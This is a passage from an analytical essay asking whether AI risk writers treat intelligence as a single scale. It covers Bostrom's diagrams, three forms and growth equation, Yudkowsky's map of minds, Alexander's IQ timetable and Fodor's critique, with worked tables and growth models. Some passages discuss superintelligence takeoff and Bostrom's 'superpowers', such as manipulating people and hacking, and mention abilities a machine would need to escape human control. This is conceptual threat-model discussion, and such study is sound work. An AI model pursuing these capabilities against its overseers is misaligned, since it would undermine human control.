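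### Bostrom's version

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a mostly favourable review of Bostrom's 2014 book, says that Bostrom suggests (p. 70) the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. Davis's review described the gap below humans, between man and mouse. A sentence from the book, quoted in the collection *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, makes the point common to both comparisons. Bostrom writes that the gap between a dumb and a clever person looks large to us, but that on a less parochial view they have "nearly indistinguishable minds".

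The two reviewers' gaps matter for different conclusions. The gap Davis described is the basis of the timetable he rejected, in which AI passes quickly through the human range. If the gap above Einstein is large, a superintelligence might have enormous advantages over us. Neither claim follows from the other. Someone could agree that Einstein is close to the village idiot and still think no mind could be much better than Einstein's.

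Some of Bostrom's arguments that minds could be more intelligent than Einstein don't depend on a diagram or on comparing the sizes of gaps in intelligence. He suggests that humans are probably the stupidest biological species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and that we filled this niche because we got there first. As Brundage notes, he also lists advantages that digital minds would have, such as being easy to copy and edit and having easily expandable memory.

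The claim that AI would pass quickly through the human range, by contrast, depends on the spacing of the scale. A defender might say that design is the right thing to measure, because AI developers have to build designs. On this view, once they had built something as good as the village idiot's brain, they would need only a minor modification to match Einstein's.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* challenges this inference by arguing that two very similar designs can perform very differently, because a small change is enough to break a machine. For example, a dead person's brain can closely resemble a live one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living humans.

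The same text offers another explanation of why people differ in intelligence. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them. If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from such mutations, the balance between these two processes roughly determines how wide it is. We would then expect clever and less clever people to exist whether or not AI developers could easily cross the range between them. The argument depends on how much of the variation comes from harmful mutations, but it shows that someone can accept Yudkowsky's claim about brain designs and still reject the timetable.

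### The popular versions

Many people probably met the scale in *The AI Revolution*, a two-part series by the blogger Tim Urban (2015) that drew intelligence as a staircase. In a passage quoted by Kottke (2015) in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, Urban describes an AI that starts at the level of a village idiot, with the goal of making itself more intelligent. When it reaches Einstein's level, the work becomes easier and it can make bigger leaps. Those leaps take it far past any human and allow even bigger ones.

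Urban claims in his series that the leaps in intelligence get bigger. This compares distances, so the series belongs in that class. The village idiot and Einstein are less important to his argument. If we replace "intelligence" with "skill at designing AI", we no longer need either of them, and the claim becomes that the better a machine is at designing AI, the faster it improves at it. That might still be false, but it no longer puts all minds on one scale.

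Urban was a populariser, so his wording is evidence against risk writers only to the extent that they endorsed it. Some endorsed his posts. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, wrote that he agreed with the posts in general but that many details needed correcting or clarifying, and that they were probably among the most-read introductions since a 2006 book by Kurzweil. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, called the series a "perfect primer for the layperson". BlueDot Impact has since included Urban's first part in its audio versions of course readings. These endorsements are weaker evidence of what risk writers think than their own writing would be, and none of them mentions the staircase.

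Of these texts, the *Superintelligence FAQ* depends most on how far apart the scale places different minds. Scott Alexander, the blogger who popularised the phrase "motte and bailey", wrote it in 2016, loosely adapting Bostrom's book. He asks readers to imagine an extended IQ scale and warns in capital letters that IQ doesn't work this way. In his example, AI starts at the level of a rat in 2020 and gains two points a year. Alexander first uses a scale on which Einstein is far above the average person, then replaces it with one on which they are almost level.

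| Mind | Points on first scale | AI arrives | Points on second scale | AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

The order of the minds is the same on both scales, and so is the rate of progress. Only the spacing has changed, and it has cut the time between the average human and Einstein from fifty years to one. Alexander concludes that there might not be enough time to react. (On the first scale every date after 2020 is five years late, because the climb from 10 to 30 points should take ten years. This doesn't affect the fifty-year gap.)

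Alexander justifies the second scale by the history of evolution. It took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, but only about five million to get from chimps to humans. Getting from the average human to Einstein took no further evolution, just random variation. But the second scale doesn't follow this history, because it puts 30 points between the rat and the chimp and 38 between the chimp and the average human. If points were proportional to years of evolution, a chimp would be only three points below the average human, and AI would cross that gap in eighteen months instead of nineteen years. That would make Alexander's conclusion more alarming, but it would also put chimps close to people, which Yudkowsky's diagram doesn't do. The one-year warning therefore depends on numbers in the table that the evolutionary evidence doesn't determine.

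Alexander also needs the scale to be spaced differently in different parts of the FAQ. In his second timetable, superintelligences arrive by 2060 and are as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot, which is ten points on the scale. Later he repeats the comparison and says that such machines might have the kind of advantage over us that we have over lions. But the scale puts even a chimp 38 points below the average human. So the gap between Einstein and the village idiot has to be small for the short timetable to work and very large for the comparison with lions to work. This is a flaw in the argument, but both versions are single scales, so it is not the switch at issue in the motte-and-bailey charge.

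Some of the FAQ's other arguments for rapid progress don't depend on the table. For example, in 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start. In September 2015 still no program had beaten a professional without a head start, but in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go players can be ranked by who beats whom, so this example doesn't require a general scale of intelligence. It shows that AI can pass quickly through the human range in one ability, but not whether it will do so in others.

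### Numbers that nobody measured

No writer in the sample claims to have measured a machine's intelligence. Alexander comes closest when he imagines moving a human-level AI to a computer two hundred times more powerful. He writes that it might be a stretch to expect its IQ to go from 100 to 20,000, then asks whether it could reach 200 or 300 and answers that it is hard to say. He had said earlier that his scale was invented, so it would be unfair to treat these figures as measurements. Still, a reader who remembers only the figures could believe that an IQ of 300 is a definite amount of intelligence.

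Alexander then makes a better argument, which doesn't rely on IQ. Suppose the AI has the same thoughts but has them two hundred times faster. If it used to make a revolutionary discovery every five years, it would now make one about every nine days. "Two hundred times" is meaningful here because time has units. *Superintelligence 5* points out that someone who thought ten times as fast would probably find a fact on the internet ten times as fast. But it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten, especially as there are different ways to improve it.

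## Where risk writers deny a single scale, and what "mind design space" means

Risk writers who say they never believed in a single scale point to their work on the space of possible minds. Some of that work is older than any of the criticism. But most of the work is about differences in design, and someone can believe that minds could differ endlessly in design and still rank them all from less to more intelligent.

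To reject the single scale, a text has to deny that any one formula is the correct measure of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence much as Legg does, as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, but add that it "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". The word "nonarbitrary" matters because anyone can make up a formula that gives every mind a number.

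### Yudkowsky's map of minds

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, according to Edge's *The Space of Possible Minds*. Yudkowsky gave his version in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), an essay on the website Read the Sequences. People often ask him what AIs will be like. He calls this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, as humans do. He argues that any two AI designs might have less in common than a human has with a petunia. Humans and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has barely changed in two billion years.

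The essay includes a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be people in some sense. A wider region contains the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into. These regions all lie within a sphere of minds in general, which also includes AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere lies within a larger space of optimisation processes, where Yudkowsky places natural selection.

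Yudkowsky (2002) had already explained why the human dot is so small in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. If an eye needed five parts, each with its own gene, and a fifth of the population carried each gene, only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. A gene that is useful only in combination with others can't spread until the others are common, so complex organs end up nearly the same throughout a species. The remaining variation is on the "surface", and it looks large to us because we compete over it.

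In the 2008 essay Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a description a trillion bits long can take 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> forms, a number with about 301 billion digits. He says a statement about all the minds that a trillion bits can describe has that many chances to be false, while a statement that at least one such mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. He concludes that we should resist generalising over all of mind design space. He thinks people generalise this way mainly by putting themselves in the machine's place and asking what they would do.

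The number of possible minds can't by itself make a generalisation false. However many designs there are, no mind can name the largest prime number, because no largest prime exists. Yudkowsky allows for this by restricting his claim to logically consistent properties. His argument is strongest against predictions based only on familiarity with people.

None of this rejects a single scale. Yudkowsky describes transhuman minds as possibly "smarter than us, or much smarter than us" but doesn't explain what the comparison measures. In the same year, he drew his scale of intelligence as a line running from the mouse to beyond Einstein.

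One aside in the essay, however, is hard to reconcile with a single scale. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which would need unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky jokes that it is awfully stupid for a mind of infinite power, because it can't recognise itself in a mirror. Yet AIXI gets the highest possible score on the formula that Legg and Hutter proposed for measuring intelligence. An agent can therefore score highest on a single scale and still fail at something most toddlers can do. Yudkowsky leaves the topic for another time.

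### Designs and scores

Two cars can differ in thousands of parts, so a map of all possible cars would need thousands of dimensions. Every car still has one top speed, so all cars can be ranked by top speed, with some ties. The same is true of any score that gives each design a single number, however many dimensions the designs have. Yudkowsky's map of possible minds could therefore be accurate in every detail whether or not a single scale of intelligence exists.

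The dispute is over whether intelligence is like a car's top speed or like its overall quality, which also depends on how much the buyer cares about seats, fuel and safety. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* illustrates the second possibility with a "Football Quotient", which adds up how good somebody is at dribbling, shooting and so on. The total gives a rough idea of how good a player is. But the post also compares GPT-4 with a trained monkey. The monkey can kick a ball and GPT-4 can explain the offside rule, so which is better at football depends on what we decide to add up.

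We can also apply Yudkowsky's moral to the scale itself, although he doesn't. "Of any two minds, one is at least as intelligent as the other" is a generalisation over all of mind design space. If it means "at least as good at everything", a single pair of minds can refute it, such as a chess program and a toddler, each of which is better than the other at something. If it means "at least as high on a certain formula", no pair can refute it, because the formula gives both minds a number. The size of mind design space is therefore a reason to doubt that dominance ranks every pair of minds, but not a reason to doubt that a chosen formula does.

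Some writers combine mind design space with a definition that leads towards measuring intelligence with one number. Yampolskiy (2014) treats the space of all minds as a space of computer programs that exhibit intelligence, and accepts Legg's definition. Intelligence Explosion's *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* starts from the same definition but points out that if Bill Gates gave you ten billion dollars, you could achieve your goals in many more environments without being more intelligent. The text therefore divides an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses.

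Dividing one quantity by another requires a number for each, so this is a single scale, at least in principle. It is also a poor scale for judging danger. Suppose one machine achieves twice as much as another by using ten times the resources. It is a fifth as intelligent by this definition, but people have more reason to worry about it.

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares make the point about designs with engines instead of cars. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but all turn other kinds of energy into mechanical energy. On this view, intelligence is likewise defined by the work it does, which Yudkowsky and Soares divide into predicting events and steering them. They think it is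 fairly straightforward to check how good somebody is at prediction, whereas steering involves an extra degree of freedom. One machine could predict better and another steer better, and nobody could rank such a pair without choosing how to weight the two skills.

The critics have maps of minds too. On his blog The Technium, Kelly draws a landscape of possible intelligences in which each hill is a different type and height shows how well a mind suits its type. A mind can get stuck near the top of one hill, unable to cross to a higher one, and Kelly says that getting higher depends on the type of intelligence, not its "sheer power". This landscape rules out a single scale, whereas Yudkowsky's map doesn't, because it has no heights. But Kelly also expects some general intelligences to be "superior to our mind in many ways", as he writes in the post *A Taxonomy of Minds*. He and Yudkowsky agree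 that the space is vast and that some minds in it would surpass ours. Talk of mind space is therefore poor evidence of whether a writer accepts a single scale.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sorts minds by kind in *The Hidden Pattern* (2006). According to *Ben Goertzel's "Kinds of Minds"*, which summarises the relevant chapter, he asks whether a mind has vast or modest resources, whether it has one body, several or none, whether it is fully unified, and whether it depends on a society. None of the last three questions ranks minds by intelligence. But in *Intelligence, Mind*, Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, and somebody could try to score that ability. His work is also weak evidence of what risk writers think, because his stated interest is in how to create artificial minds.

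### Many parts

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper comes closer to rejecting a single scale than his map does. In it, he says he is biased against the search for a "single essence of intelligence", and he blames that search for AI's previous failures. He thinks researchers suffered from "physics envy" and built each project on one idea, such as logic or parallel processing, hoping that everything else a mind does would follow from it. He instead describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another. For instance, there is some evidence that people use the brain's equipment for recognising faces to acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, so a designer who left it out of an early AI might lose more than face recognition.

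These claims are about how intelligence works, though, and an engine with many parts still has one power output. The dependence between the parts may even favour a single scale. Yudkowsky compares them to a heart, whose removal stops the whole system instead of making it less efficient. If minds were like that throughout, it would be hard for one to be brilliant in some ways and hopeless in others. He also writes with no apparent unease about what makes one human "slightly smarter" than another.

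In the paper, Yudkowsky makes an accusation against AI researchers similar to the one critics now make against risk writers. He says they have used a "bait-and-switch technique". The phrase "intelligent AI" suggests a recognisable person, but researchers redefined it while presenting designs that lacked most of what makes up human intelligence. He would let researchers relax the requirements on how a machine achieves intelligence, but not the standard for judging the result. So he knew about this kind of fault three years before Shackel named the motte and bailey, though that doesn't show he avoided it himself.

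### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom goes further in chapter 3 of his 2014 book, where he concedes that his definition of superintelligence is vague and that systems with rather different abilities could meet it. He therefore distinguishes three forms. One is speed superintelligence, and his example is a simulated human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

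To illustrate a collective superintelligence, he imagines a planet with a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as superior to human intelligence as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

Bostrom then compares what the three forms of superintelligence could do directly, without first building something better. He writes that "there may be no definite ordering" (p. 58). A speed superintelligence would be best at long series of steps that must be done in order, while a collective one would be best at problems that divide into parts. He adds that quality superintelligence would be the most capable "in some vague sense".

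This does deny a single scale, but only for superintelligences. All three forms could beat a person at every task without any one of them beating the others at every task. The line from mouse to chimp to human would then continue upwards and split into branches. Page 58 is therefore compatible with the order of the minds in the diagram on page 70, though a single arrow for AI is hard to draw if the possible superintelligences at the top have no order.

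Bostrom's evidence for different qualities of intelligence counts against a single scale more generally. People with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other ways. Some autistic people find social situations very difficult but function well in other areas. He infers that human talents need specialised circuits as well as enough general intelligence, and that there may be talents no human has because nobody has the circuits for them. Unlike the heart in Yudkowsky's example, one of these circuits can be missing while the rest of the mind still works.

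Bostrom also explains what he means when he calls animal intelligence lower. A zebrafish has the intelligence it needs for its own way of life, but he is interested in complex tasks that matter to humans. That amounts to giving those tasks more weight than others, which is reasonable in a book about what machines might do to us. It makes ranking people above zebrafish defensible, but it doesn't establish a ranking that holds for every choice of tasks.

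Other people easily return to a single scale when they retell Bostrom's account. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrates the quality form of superintelligence by comparing Einstein with "someone intellectually challenged". Bostrom instead compares species, and he warns on page 93 that the difference between a genius and an average person is the wrong model for superintelligence.

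At least one early critic noticed that Bostrom's definition was many-sided. *machine learning futures 6* (2016) reads him as describing an intelligence that outperforms us "in all its facets", and objects that this may be impossible. People can communicate only a fraction of what they think, whereas computers can share their results about as fast as they produce them. If our emotional intelligence developed because of this limitation, a machine might need the same limitation to acquire it, and would then lose some of its other advantages. The objection is to the claim that a machine could surpass us in every facet, not to a single scale. Bostrom could reply that the machine need only outperform us in virtually all domains, as his definition says, or that it could understand emotions without thinking as slowly as we communicate.

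Bostrom doesn't worry much about uneven abilities because, he says, each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is equal. An early AI might have the strengths and weaknesses of a nerd, but if it were good enough at improving itself, it could acquire social skills later. This may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering. By Bostrom's own account, present-day humans have the same indirect reach if we can eventually create a superintelligence, so two minds can have equal reach and still differ greatly in what they can do now.

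### An IQ of 6,455

Bostrom's best-known caveat, on page 93, is that neither IQ nor the Elo ratings used for chess players would be useful here, though it would be convenient to measure any mind with a familiar metric. An IQ score is informative because researchers know what tends to accompany it. People with an IQ of 130, for example, are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and in demanding jobs. Nobody has such data for an AI with an IQ of 6,455, which might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that answer typical test questions very well and do little else. Bostrom thinks newer tests that can also be given to machines would have a similar drawback for his purposes, since a superhuman score wouldn't show what a machine could achieve in the world.

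The caveat is about measuring intelligence and doesn't deny that it comes in amounts, just as a furnace still has a temperature when the thermometer inside it breaks. Bostrom says we wouldn't even know whether the AI had "as much general intelligence as a normal human adult", which suggests that there is an amount to know. In the paragraph just before the caveat, he says that a superintelligence may be smart in the sense that an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm.

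His alternative to IQ, however, is a multidimensional profile rather than a scale, though he doesn't call it that. He lists six strategically important tasks for an AI: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. A system good enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". He thinks an engineering AI could conceivably have the technology superpower and lack skills in other areas, though he also suspects that it might need a wide range of abilities to do the job.

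The single scale returns in chapter 7. On page 105 Bostrom asks readers to think about the vast space of possible minds, where the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are "virtual clones". On page 107 he treats intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible artificial agent. The two pictures are compatible, because each mind in the space can be given a score for intelligence. But placing agents on one axis ranks them all, including the superintelligences that page 58 says may have no definite ordering. Bostrom says that intelligence and motivation are independent "in a sense" and that "we can think of them" as axes, so he may intend the graph only as an illustration.

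### The answer "No"

The most direct denial is in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*. Their answer begins with "No." They say they agree with the critique behind the question, and they cite Davis's review in a note as an example of that critique.

In their version of the critique, the mistake is to treat intelligence like a fluid, so that putting more AI research in gets more intelligence out. They then concede that more computing hardware won't always produce smarter AIs, that greater intelligence won't always bring greater power, and that progress may run into bottlenecks. Someone could accept all of this and still believe in a single scale, just as wealth is a single quantity even though it is hard to increase and doesn't always bring power.

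But Yudkowsky and Soares also write that animal intelligence "is not a single scalar quantity", which does deny the single scale. They add that humans still far outclass chimpanzees, and that machines could outclass humans in the same way. A "qualitative gap" of this kind doesn't require a scale. For example, people might be better than chimpanzees at every task that matters for controlling the future, whichever of them is better at climbing trees. The page has no diagram and doesn't compare the sizes of two gaps.

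Its opening is less careful, because right after "No", Yudkowsky and Soares add that there are "levels AI hasn't reached". Levels are usually in order, but they could have meant levels in each of many abilities, and the rest of the page doesn't depend on the word.

### The order of dates

The table sets the denials beside the texts that use a scale and the main objections to it.

| Year | Text or event | What it contributed |
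|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Yudkowsky's paper | Rejected a single essence of intelligence |
| 2006 | Hofstadter's remark at the Singularity Summit | Objected to Einstein's position on the line |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's essay with the diagrams | Put a mouse, people and machines on one line |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's map of minds | Stressed the variety of designs, but kept "smarter than us" |
| 2014 | Bostrom's book | Doubted any definite ordering (p. 58), drew the line (p. 70), dismissed machine IQ (p. 93), made intelligence an axis (p. 107) |
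| 2014 | Davis's review | Objected to treating intelligence as one-dimensional |
| 2016 | *Superintelligence FAQ* | Used an invented IQ scale, with a warning that IQ doesn't work this way |
| 2017 | Kelly's essay | Denied that there is a ladder of intelligence |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares's web page | Denied that intelligence is a simple scalar, citing Davis |

Bostrom's doubts were already in the book that Davis reviewed, so it would be fairer to complain that the book is inconsistent, though the evidence for that is mixed. His doubts are about ordering superintelligences and about IQ tests, and neither contradicts a line on which people are above mice. The evidence from amusia, which suggests that intelligence has several dimensions, is harder to reconcile with the claims about how far apart minds are on the line.

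Yudkowsky's record is harder to interpret. He wrote his 2002 paper six years before the diagrams, so he didn't write it to protect them. The paper is also compatible with them, since a mind with many parts can still have a place on a line. The 2025 page is harder to reconcile with the diagrams, which put animals and people on one line. He may have changed his mind in the seventeen years between them, or always thought of the line as a simplification, and we can't tell which from the dates. Of the denials in the table, only the 2025 page responds to a critic of the single scale, eleven years after Davis wrote his review, so it is the only one that could be a retreat in response to criticism.

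## Which steps of the superintelligence argument need a single scale

Giving up the single scale costs a risk writer something only if the argument needs it. Some steps do and others don't.

### Fodor's three senses of "intelligence"

James Fodor examined several of these steps in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, the first of five posts he published on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018. He accuses Bostrom of equivocating between three senses of "intelligence" in *Superintelligence*. On page 22 it is the ability to do most or all cognitive tasks that people can do. On pages 70 and 76 it is a quantity measured along one dimension, a general mental effectiveness that resembles IQ. On page 107 it is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

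Fodor argues that the two senses of intelligence can't be the same. The tasks people can do include writing poetry and making friends. Some of the skills involved help each other, while others interfere with each other. IQ tests mostly measure memory and reasoning with words, numbers and shapes, so a high score doesn't guarantee skill at planning. He then estimates how plausible four of Bostrom's conclusions are under each sense.

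| Sense of "intelligence" | Quick takeoff | All superpowers | Absurd goals | No change to goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most human cognitive tasks | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| One measured quantity | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

A takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. The superpowers are Bostrom's six strategically important tasks, such as hacking and manipulating people. The usual example of an absurd goal is filling the universe with paperclips.

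No sense of intelligence in Fodor's table is rated "likely" for all four outcomes, so in his view Bostrom can reach all four conclusions only by changing what he means by "intelligence". Fodor admits that the entries are vague and subjective. Two of the four outcomes also concern goals, and there he contrasts a broad set of abilities with skill at planning. That part of the charge is close to Müller and Cannon's, and its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone ranks minds on a single scale.

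The single scale matters for the claim that takeoff would be quick. Bostrom says a superintelligence would be better than people at improving AI, because that is a cognitive task. Here intelligence means being good at many tasks. He then says that its intelligence would grow exponentially, which treats intelligence as one quantity. Fodor thinks this leaves Bostrom with a dilemma. If intelligence is a mixture of many distinct abilities, there may be no single thing to increase, and so no reason to expect runaway growth. If it is one quantity, like IQ, a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless at building AIs.

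Bostrom could easily answer the second half of the dilemma by saying that the quantity that grows is skill at designing AI, since a machine with a lot of that skill can't be useless at designing AI. The first half is harder to answer, because he would then need to explain why the machine's other abilities should grow too.

### Dominance, with numbers

A step in the argument might need no ranking of minds, or it might need only dominance. It might need a full order, in which any two minds are either equal or one is ahead. Or it might need measured distances, so that we can say how far ahead one mind is.

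Suppose we give two systems, x and y, scores on n abilities. Then x dominates y if

x<sub>i</sub> ≥ y<sub>i</sub> for every ability i, and x<sub>i</sub> > y<sub>i</sub> for at least one.

As with the students' marks, the choice of weights can change the order only if neither system dominates the other. The last two columns of the table below give weighted averages, first with equal weights and then with a weight of 0.8 on the fourth ability and the rest split equally among the others.

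| System | Abilities | Equal weights | 0.8 on the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 90, 80, 95, 70 | 83.75 | 73.7 |
| B | 99, 99, 99, 20 | 79.25 | 35.8 |

System A dominates the human. System B does not, although it is nearly perfect at three of the four abilities. It falls behind the human overall once the fourth ability counts for more than about 62% of the total. That much weight would be odd if the abilities were four kinds of puzzle, but less odd if the fourth were the ability to carry out a plan for months without losing track of it and we wanted to know whether the system could run a company.

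Dominance doesn't rank A against B either. B ranks above A if the fourth ability gets less than about 18% of the weight. But we can know that A beats the human without settling that weight, or whether the step from 50 to 60 on one ability equals the step from 50 to 60 on another. Dominance needs only an order within each ability.

### What the definitions need

Good's ultraintelligent machine has to dominate every person, which is a stricter test than beating an average person. If anyone scored 75 on the fourth ability, system A would fail Good's test. Dominance already includes being better at designing machines, so Good doesn't have to say how clever anyone is. The word "far" in his definition requires a margin, but we can measure that separately in each activity, for instance by how long the machine takes.

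Chalmers (2010) makes stronger assumptions in *The Singularity*. His AI+ must be more intelligent than "the most intelligent human", which assumes that people can be ordered by intelligence, with someone at the top. His AI++, or superintelligence, must be at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse, which requires comparing distances. Chalmers says he assumes a measure of intelligence for simplicity, and he later restates the argument without it.

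Bostrom's definition needs only near-dominance. But "virtually all domains" requires us to count domains, and the count depends on how we divide them. System B beats the human at three abilities out of four. If we split each of those three into ten narrower ones and leave the fourth whole, B wins at 30 out of 31, or 97%, which sounds like virtually all. If we instead split only the fourth, and B loses to the human at all ten parts, the same system wins at 3 out of 13.

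The choice of domains therefore partly determines what counts as superintelligent, much as the choice of weights affects a single score. An exception for something like appreciating perfume is harmless, but an exception for an ability that a machine would need to escape human control is not. Bostrom answers this by listing six tasks he considers strategically important, but the list is a further claim about what matters that isn't part of the definition.

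Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, offers the definition "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means steering the future towards preferred outcomes in many different fields without using much computation. He then suggests that, in discussing the intelligence explosion, we may be better off describing intelligence as the "smartish stuff" that comes out of brains and lets people play chess, sell bonds and discover gravity. He doesn't think it would matter much whether we called a machine intelligent if it could build a Dyson sphere, a shell around a star that collects its energy.

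We can identify a machine by what it can build without ranking minds. But the same informal definition describes a machine that has this stuff "in large quantities", which suggests that intelligence is a substance measured by volume. Twelve years later, Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the idea that intelligence is like a fluid. The definition doesn't need the phrase "in large quantities", since "a machine that could do such things much better than we can" would serve the same purpose.

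### A growth equation with one variable

The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows Eden and colleagues in dividing such hypotheses into three parts: they name a quantity, say that its growth will accelerate, and say that this will cause a break in human history. In the version Thorstad examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Bostrom writes its growth as an equation:

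dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it is changing. O is optimisation power, the effort going into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives some of Bostrom's examples. Better diet and public health can make people cleverer, but the returns diminish quickly, so recalcitrance rises steeply. An AI that needs more hardware can be easier to improve, because its owners can buy more.

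The guide describes the equation as true by definition, since recalcitrance is whatever we have to divide effort by to get the growth we see. We therefore can't predict growth from the equation until we specify how O and R will behave. Bostrom's crucial claim about O is that, after a point he calls crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, so a more intelligent system can put in more effort. If O = cI, where c is a constant, and R stays the same, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c/R)I, which is exponential growth. With c/R at 0.2 a year, intelligence doubles about every three and a half years.

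This version needs a single scale with measured distances and a zero, because without a zero we couldn't make effort proportional to I. Chalmers warns that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

Bostrom gives his many-dimensional alternative to the single number in a note (p. 273), and MIRI also quotes his remark that the equations are "intended for illustration only". In one of his illustrations, intelligence reaches infinity after eighteen months, though he adds that recalcitrance would rise before then, as the system approached the physical limits of information processing.

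According to MIRI, Bostrom's position assumes that intelligence is a number one could do calculus with only in a toy model. MIRI replaces the equation with five questions. Will the first superintelligence come from AI that improves itself? How much of that improvement will come from an ability that helps to improve itself, such as programming? Will improvements to this ability accelerate or keep stalling? Will the abilities we care about more directly improve along with it? How long will this take?

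These questions don't mention an amount of intelligence, so they are a real alternative to the equation. MIRI also defends the use of vague quantities by imagining a Sumerian merchant, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that "society's knowledge level" will grow faster and faster. The merchant would have been right about something important, even though there turned out to be several different explosions of knowledge and no such level to measure.

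But he could not have said when. Bostrom concludes that AI will probably take between minutes and a few years to pass from human level to superintelligence, though he doesn't exclude decades. A vague quantity can support a prediction that growth will speed up, but predicting whether the change will take months or decades requires more than that.

Crossover is one step of the argument that doesn't need a scale of intelligence, because we can define it by who does the work of improving the system. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates it with Google. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Google would be much closer to crossover if its products also organised its employees' thoughts and drove their cars. We can calculate these effects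 from working time without measuring how intelligent Google is.

The guide's author isn't persuaded by Bostrom's timetable, and thinks the most controversial step is the claim that heavy investment in human-level AI would either produce explosive growth by itself or soon bring crossover. Thorstad likewise argues that the singularity hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. Both objections apply whether or not intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

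### Abilities that improve one another

One commenter on Fodor's post called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve itself in several ways at once. Another pointed out that the abilities might reinforce each other, as they arguably did in human evolution, and that the mathematics then allows the same runaway growth as with one variable.

A small model shows how this works. Let x be a system's skill at programming and y its skill at designing chips, and suppose that each skill improves only through the other:

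dx/dt = ay  
dy/dt = bx

Better chips speed up progress in programming at a rate set by a, and better programs speed up progress in chip design at a rate set by b. Neither skill improves itself. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²x/dt² = abx, so in the long run both skills grow exponentially at a rate of √(ab). With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the rate is √0.04 = 0.2, the same as in the one-variable example. If b = 0, programming does nothing for chip design, so y never changes and x grows only linearly. The table starts both skills at 1.

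| Time | Programming, b = 0.1 | Chip design, b = 0.1 | Programming, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 20 | 81.9 | 41.0 | 9 |

The commenter who brought up the mathematics said that all the eigenvalues, the numbers that give the growth rates of a system of equations like this one, must be positive. That condition is stricter than necessary. The eigenvalues here are 0.2 and −0.2, and the positive one is enough because the shrinking part of the solution soon stops mattering.

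The model doesn't need a rate of exchange between programming and chip design, which a single scale of intelligence would have to include. If we measure chip design in units a tenth the size, so that every chip design score is ten times higher, a becomes 0.04 and b becomes 1, but their product is still 0.04 and the growth rate is still 0.2. The model does need a scale with measured distances for each skill.

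Fodor accepts that abilities could reinforce each other but says Bostrom doesn't argue for it. He adds that they could just as well inhibit each other, and that with dozens of abilities the interactions would be very complicated. The model supports his point about inhibition. If we change b to −0.1, so that chip design gets worse as programming gets better, programming stops rising at about 2.2, when chip design reaches zero. A third commenter had argued that an AI better than people at every cognitive task would also be better at improving every ability. Fodor replied that this needn't produce exponential growth, because being good at something may have little to do with being able to improve it. For example, a strong chess program is no help in designing a stronger one.

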